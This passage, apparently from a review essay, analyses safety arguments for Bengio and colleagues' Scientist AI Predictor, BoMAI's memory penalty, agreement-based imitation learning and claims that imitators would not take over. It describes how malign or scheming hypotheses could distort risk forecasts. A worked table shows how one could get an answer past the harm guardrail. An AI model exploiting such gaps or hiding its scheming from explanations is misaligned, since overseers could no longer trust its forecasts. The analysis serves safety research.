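Limiting the inputs of each mechanism would also give less protection here, because the program that supplies the mechanisms sees the full statement, including any names and dates. It could return ordinary biochemistry for "drug A damaged livers in 2015" and a more convenient mechanism for "drug B will damage livers in 2031". The paper requires the future to reuse past mechanisms, which stops the program from inventing a new one, but the formal version only requires the mechanism to match that of some past statement. The program could therefore give the new drug the mechanism of a sugar pill. In their commentary, Bengio and colleagues describe the reused mechanisms as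 those of analogous past events. Enforcing that would close the gap, but someone would have to define which events are analogous.

Plain-language names are also less informative in this class, because many programs can express the same model. Bengio and colleagues note that the data can't show whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way around. Similarly, one program might name the manufacturer as the source of a false forecast, while another produces identical forecasts without mentioning it. Both programs fit the data equally well, and the prior favors the shorter one, even if it's harder to read.

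### Why a broad class includes schemers

A hypothesis class that can express every computable theory of human behavior can also express every computable schemer. Because every program must have a positive prior, designers can't assign the schemers zero weight. They also can't reliably screen schemers out, because no general procedure can examine arbitrary programs and decide which ones will ever give a particular kind of false answer (Rice's theorem).

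Bengio and colleagues reply that mechanisms capable of sustaining a difficult harmful plan should take up only a small part of the class, because most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure this requires. That is plausible before any data are taken into account. But most mechanisms don't describe people either, and the data rule out nearly all of them. The risk depends on how common schemers are among the hypotheses that still fit, and a good account of human text already contains planners that a malign version of that account could reuse.

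### Limiting memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses memory to separate dangerous hypotheses from safe ones. The paper's agent, BoMAI, seeks rewards, unlike the Predictor, but faces a similar problem with its hypotheses. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the session, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase the current session's reward. Influencing the outside world should be useless to it, because its actions can't affect anything outside until it has received all of that reward.

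BoMAI still has to learn what its reward is. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number the operator types. Another is that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could later alter. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data. But under the second, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram of the real situation doesn't guarantee reassuring behavior, because the system acts on the model it has learned.

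Each hypothesis in the class is a program that can use unlimited memory between sessions but only ℓ cells during one. Its prior is proportional to *β*^ℓ, with *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* is one-tenth, twenty extra cells make a hypothesis 10²⁰ times less probable. Unlike the penalties on running time, this one applies only to memory used during a session. The class can still contain the truth, because nothing outside the sealed room affects a session. A true hypothesis can leave the outside world frozen during the session and update it after the door opens, while a hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward must track them as they happen.

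Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts for a session don't depend on outside events that the session's actions caused. Their main assumption is that any hypothesis that isn't benign, but predicts almost perfectly from some point on, needs more session memory than the truth. They then prove that as *β* approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI's leading hypothesis eventually becomes benign and stays so approaches one. The proof combines three facts:

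1. Since the class contains the truth, the leading hypothesis eventually predicts almost perfectly.
2. By the assumption, if that hypothesis isn't benign, it uses more memory than the truth.
3. A small enough *β* makes it unlikely that hypotheses with more memory than the truth keep returning to the lead. If the truth starts with over 1,000 times their combined weight, the chance is below one in 1,000.

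The assumption is the weakest part. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks, using the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each. The network's widest layer had 8 to 24 units in the three simplest tasks, which had two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two tasks with 24 variables. They call the evidence preliminary. It comes from unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about how a model of a room compares with a model of the same room plus part of the world outside.

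A scheming agent could also exploit the unlimited memory between sessions. A program could simulate the agent there, let it plan at length, and carry only a short instruction into the next session. The instruction would take a few extra cells of session memory, and with a small enough *β* those cells would be enough to favor the truth over the agent's hypothesis. But if the agent had also found a more compact way to predict what happens in the room, its hypothesis might need less session memory than the truth, and the assumption would fail.

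Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't limit how many sessions BoMAI needs, so it allows a disastrous mistake early on. The theorem also covers only the leading hypothesis, while the Scientist AI averages over all of them.

The larger obstacle to using this method for the Scientist AI is that the method depends on the sealed room. BoMAI can treat the outside world as frozen because that is accurate for its purposes. The Scientist AI's guardrail has to forecast what will happen in the world after the system releases an answer, and the memory penalty discourages exactly that kind of calculation. The penalty would therefore count against true hypotheses as well as those containing schemers.

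### Where agents may appear

A system that explains human data needs agents in its hypotheses, because a hypothesis class without them would bring back the error about the forum posts. But it needs them mainly to explain what people say and do. To explain the data, it doesn't need hypotheses in which the manufacturer's wishes directly determine whether a drug damages livers.

Designers could build this into the graphs by letting arrows from an agent's wants and beliefs lead only to that agent's own thoughts and actions. The manufacturer's wish to sell could then lead it to pay for posts, bribe a laboratory or change the pill's ingredients. Those actions could have further effects, but the wish could not change the drug's effect on the liver without some action in between. This rule would exclude the version of the malign hypothesis in which the manufacturer simply decides the outcome, and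 keep the paid-posts hypothesis. It should also keep the true hypothesis, since wishes in our world take effect through what people do.

The 2026 class has no such rule, and adding one would not be enough. Mechanisms for physical outcomes would also need a short list of relevant inputs, and the program would have to give the same mechanism to every event of the same kind, so that neither the mechanisms nor the program could handle the regulator's question as a special case. Where only a large learned network predicts well, designers might be unable to meet these conditions and would then have to rely more on inspecting the system's explanations during use.

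Simulators outside our world could still satisfy the rule, because setting the result of a trial would be one of their actions. Designers could exclude them by requiring every agent to belong to the world that the records describe. If we live in a simulation whose owners intervene, the system could then never detect this, but that limitation seems acceptable in return for a reliable answer about a migraine drug.

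## What a surviving malign hypothesis could do, and how a system can limit it

If a malign hypothesis survives these penalties and restrictions, the harm it can do depends on its weight and on whether its agent wants a risk to look smaller or larger than it is. The numbers in the table are invented, and an honest hypothesis has the rest of the weight.

| Question | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | Answer if the malign one has 1% | Answer if it has 60% |
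|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the migraine drug damage patients' livers? | 30% | 0% | 29.7% | 12% |
| Will it cause fatal heart attacks? | 2% | 0% | 1.98% | 0.8% |
| Will a rival's drug cause thousands of strokes? | 0.01% | 100% | 1.01% | 60% |

The agent needs far more weight to hide a risk than to invent one. Even with 60% of the weight, it can't push an answer below 40% of its honest value, because the honest hypothesis still contributes its share. To make the 30% risk look like 1%, it would need about 97%. But 1% is enough to make the danger from the rival's drug look a hundred times greater, which could keep that drug off the market.

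Averaging protects less well when a system acts by drawing at random from its probabilities, as language models do when they write. Suppose a system drafts a regulator's decisions this way, and a hypothesis with 1% of the weight would approve drugs that no honest assessor would. Each such drug has a 1% chance of approval. Across 300 such drugs, the chance of at least one approval is 95% if nobody corrects the system along the way.

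### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace the average with a more cautious rule. Their program learns to act as a particular person would, and each of its hypotheses is an account of how that person chooses. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps the leading ones. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
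2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities, which usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose, and learns from the choice.

Suppose the person is a drug assessor, and a malign hypothesis has 60% of the weight.

| | Approve | Reject | Ask the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
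| Honest hypothesis (40%) | 10% | 90% | |
| Malign hypothesis (60%) | 95% | 5% | |
| Average | 61% | 39% | never |
| Lowest probability | 10% | 5% | 85% |

As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the program never approves a drug on its own more often than the assessor would, even if the malign hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight. If an agent predicts honestly for years and then lies about one decisive case, the hypotheses disagree about that case, so the program probably refers it to the assessor. The forum post announcing the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents asking for help in such cases as the way to avoid predictions that an inner optimizer may have corrupted.

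The overall chance of approval can still rise, because the assessor sometimes approves when asked. In this example it is 18.5% (10% plus 10% of 85%), compared with 10% if the assessor had decided alone. A single decision can at most double the chance of an action, but the increases can multiply over many decisions, so the guarantee depends on questions to the assessor becoming rare.

#### The bound and its price

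Let *w* be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of it ever dropping out of the leading group is at most *α*/*w*. They also limit how often the program asks:

expected sum of *θ*³ over all steps ≤ *A* × (24/*w* + 12) / *α*³

Here *θ* is the probability of asking at a given step and *A* is the number of possible actions. The program might never stop asking completely, but its questions have to become rarer, because otherwise the sum would grow without limit.

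A smaller *α* makes it safer to assume that the truth is among the leaders, but it admits more hypotheses that can disagree. With two actions, *w* = 1/1,000 and *α* = 1/100,000, the chance of losing the truth is at most 1%, but the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹. If *α* stays a fixed fraction of *w*, the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/*w*.

In practice, the program can do far better than its proven limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency where an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The program had about half a million hypotheses about the employee's choices. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Assuming all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the proven limit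 for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Another theorem bounds the probability that the program causes a disaster. If the person would almost never cause some event, the program is also unlikely to cause it, as long as the true hypothesis stays among the top-ranked ones. But with the travel agency's numbers, the bound is informative only for events whose probability has more than ten quadrillion zeros after the decimal point.

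All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly true and that the designers can choose an *α* well below its weight. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and they have no general advice for estimating the weight. The malign prior argument makes this estimate especially important, because the malign program in the earlier count of bits was 30 bits shorter than the honest one, so *α* would have to be smaller than one in a billion. Letting the person make many decisions at the start would usually raise the true hypothesis's weight, but not relative to a malign hypothesis that predicted all those decisions equally well.

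#### When something searches for loopholes

Even a small malign weight matters if another system searches for actions that the average permits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies agents trained to earn rewards while staying close to a predictive model of trusted behavior. The usual penalty for departing from the model is measured in bits. If a hypothesis with 1% of the weight predicts an action that a trusted person would never take, the average still gives that action a probability of 1%, so the penalty for choosing it is only 6.6 bits. A large enough reward would outweigh that. Under the rule that takes the lowest probability, the action would have a probability of zero, and no reward could justify it. The paper therefore proposes replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

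#### Can a Predictor ask for help?

Asking the person works when the system is imitating them, because their choice is correct by definition. It works less well for a question about liver damage, because the person may not know the answer. Training on their guess would also teach the system what people believe rather than what is true, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The Scientist AI could instead decline to answer when its theories make conflicting predictions. But theories that aren't malign often conflict too, so a Predictor that declined every time would not answer many unsettled scientific questions, where people most need a careful estimate.

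### Would a good imitator take over?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a simpler reason to trust imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they had it. A program that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, but training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person. They conclude that anyone who predicts a takeover needs to justify every step of the story.

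They then reply to six such stories. In one, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor might need a part that decides where to direct attention. That part would have the goal of predicting accurately, and controlling the world's resources would help it reach almost any goal.

Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part needs beliefs about what its choices do. So far, it has seen its choices affect only the calculation in progress, which ends before the prediction has any effect on the world. A model of that calculation alone explains everything the part has experienced. A model in which its choices also affect the Earth needs extra rules connecting the calculation to the Earth, so it is more complicated and no better supported. The part would therefore have no reason to think it could influence anything outside the calculation.

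This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary imitators but weaker for the Scientist AI. The Predictor has to learn what would happen if someone released its answers, so its network already represents a connection between its outputs and the world. A part that directs attention would still have to connect its own choices to those outputs, but the network would already contain some of the additional rules.

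Cohen and Hutter object to Christiano's malign prior argument. They argue that a program could select important data directly, without any agents, and that locating the data on Earth is as hard for the agents as for an honest program. Defenders of Christiano's argument dispute both claims.

Critics object that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so human data don't show what a person would do with it. Cohen and Hutter's argument also requires the imitation to be accurate at the decisive moment, but the limit on total loss allows a nearly perfect predictor to fail once. The argument does make sustained inhuman behavior implausible, but it doesn't apply to the Scientist AI, whose answers are supposed to go beyond what people would say.

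### The guardrail rule

The 2026 safety case uses predicted harm, rather than human behavior, as its standard. The designers first name a harmful event, such as "the migraine drug causes liver failure in over a thousand patients". Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail asks the Predictor how likely the event is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system withholds it. It then compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold:

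increase = log-odds(harm | do(release answer)) − log-odds(harm | do(withhold answer))

Log-odds make the rule sensitive to relative changes in small risks. A rise from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as 2.3, while a rise from 30% to 40% counts as 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail blocks answers that roughly double the odds of harm. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

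Small increases can also add up. If a hundred answers each raise the log-odds by 0.1, none reaches the threshold, but together they could raise the chance of harm from 1% to 99.6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole period of use. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than this threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this definition come from the ideal posterior.

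### The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor

The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that a Predictor is dangerous at any stage of training:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define the two terms, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. *C*, the enrichment factor, is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

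By definition, the dangerous share of each band never exceeds *C* × *R*. The overall chance is a weighted average of these shares, so it cannot exceed *C* × *R* either. This bound is useful only if *C* and *R* are small.

#### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In the earlier chatbot example, if each of the 10,000 wrong safety judgments independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

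An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Suppose there are a million dimensions and only 100 matter for the harm. If the arrow points in a random direction, those 100 account for one ten-thousandth of its squared length on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for even 1% is below one in 10⁷⁸⁰⁰.

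But a single goal inside the network could cause all 10,000 wrong judgments, so the errors don't have to point in random directions. The risk then depends on how common such goals are among networks with the same loss. They may not be very rare, because a network could reuse the planning ability it needs to predict people. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly restricts.

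#### Why training might not make them common

The argument for a small *C* is that training receives no information about the consequences of using a Predictor, so it has no signal to guide it toward a rare dangerous one. Training could still favor dangerous Predictors by accident if something it responds to, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, correlated with danger. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing Predictors with similar losses to see whether such features predict dangerous behavior in tests.

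This is a sensible experiment, but *C* remains hard to estimate because it compares trained networks with random ones that have the same loss, and random networks almost never predict well. Someone who guesses at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions has less than one chance in 10¹⁵⁹ of getting 90% right, and a useful Predictor has to do much more than that. So researchers can't find out how many accurate random networks are dangerous by generating networks at random and checking them. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors at particular loss levels, and note that finding many would refute a claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

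### Can the posterior contain malicious agents safely?

The theorem is about Predictors that depart from the posterior, including those that give a malicious-agent hypothesis more weight than the posterior does. It doesn't cover a posterior that already gives such a hypothesis too much weight, which Bengio and colleagues address in Appendix C.3.

They first argue that a posterior containing models of malicious agents still has no goals of its own. But that didn't prevent its average from falling from 30% to 12% in the question about liver damage.

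They also argue that a dominant malicious agent would show up in the system's explanations and make the guardrail more cautious. The next table tests the claim about caution, with the guardrail's threshold at 0.7. Every hypothesis gives a 1% chance of harm if the system withholds its answer, and the honest hypothesis gives a 3% chance if the system releases it.

| Hypothesis added to the honest one | Its weight | Its estimate of harm after release | System's estimate | Increase in log-odds | Guardrail |
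|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3% | 1.12 | Withholds |
| The manufacturer is hiding a dangerous impurity | 60% | 20% | 13.2% | 2.71 | Withholds |
| The manufacturer chooses the system's answers | 1% | 1% | 2.98% | 1.11 | Withholds |
| The manufacturer chooses the system's answers | 60% | 1% | 1.8% | 0.60 | Releases |

The reply works well in the hidden impurity case, because the manufacturer is an agent inside the modeled world and the hypothesis predicts the effects of the manufacturer's actions without distorting them. Giving the hypothesis more weight makes the guardrail more cautious, as Bengio and colleagues expect.

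It fails in the last row. In a hypothesis where the manufacturer chooses the answers, it also chooses the harm estimate, which it sets to 1% whether or not the system releases its answer. If that hypothesis has 60% of the weight, this is enough to get the answer past the guardrail. A hypothesis with only 1% of the weight barely changes the result, so the weakness matters only if such hypotheses become probable.

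A comment on the forum post *formal inner alignment prospectus* raises a harder case for agents inside the modeled world. Suppose "Dr Nefarious" wants to manipulate anyone who predicts him. If a system predicts his behavior correctly, he has influenced the answer, and if it doesn't, the prediction is wrong. The manufacturer's representative could do the same by choosing a statement for its effect on people who ask the system what she will say. The guardrail still offers some protection because it separately checks what releasing the forecast would cause, and she doesn't choose the result of that check.

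#### Would the agent show up in the explanations?

Asking for explanations has a similar problem. The hidden impurity is an ordinary fact in the hypothesis that contains it, so the Explainer can propose "the manufacturer is hiding an impurity" and the Predictor should find it probable. But in the 2026 design, a hypothesis is a program that determines which statements are true, so a malign one can let the manufacturer's wishes decide every important answer and still make the statement "somebody is choosing these answers" false. The honest hypothesis also makes that statement false, so the system would confidently judge it false.

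The formal model offers a way around this. Each causal program is a claim that can be true or false, and Bayes' rule fixes its probability, so the manufacturer can't lower that probability by choosing answers. With an extension that Bengio and colleagues describe, people could ask the Predictor directly how likely a given program is to be correct, and an ideal Predictor would report 60% for the malign program. But people would need to know which program to ask about and recognize what it does, which may be difficult if its code never mentions a manufacturer.

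#### Danger as the posterior measures it

The same hypothesis also affects the theorem's definition of danger. Suppose the last row describes the ideal posterior, the system answers only this one question, and the threshold for the whole period of use is also 0.7. A Predictor that matched the posterior would count as safe because the posterior puts the increase at 0.60, but if the honest hypothesis is true, the real increase is 1.12. A Predictor that ignored the manufacturer and reported 3% would protect patients better, but training would count its answer as an error and push it toward 1.8%.

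Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem measures safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth, and that their results don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They list the safety of the guarded posterior as an additional assumption, which designers have to check for each harm and each use of the system. They also warn that someone could engineer the prior or the data to make the posterior harmful.

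They offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that *C* is small. If the Predictor gets close enough to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, then the Predictor is safe too. This argument doesn't assume that dangerous Predictors are rare during training. But it depends entirely on the posterior being safe, so it doesn't rule out harm from a malign hypothesis that already has enough weight.

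### Using the most pessimistic hypothesis

The agreement method suggests a way to strengthen the guardrail. The guardrail could calculate the increase in harm under each leading hypothesis and act on the largest, instead of averaging them. In the last row of the table, the honest hypothesis gives an increase of 1.12, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. It would do the same even if the malign hypothesis had 99.9% of the weight, as long as the honest one was still among the leading hypotheses. The average increase in that case would be only 0.002.

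An agent that wanted to block an answer could then exaggerate the harm, even if its hypothesis had very little weight. That seems acceptable for a few dangerous kinds of question, but it would make a general-purpose system much less useful. The guardrail would also need a separate harm estimate from each leading hypothesis, but training teaches the Predictor to report their average.
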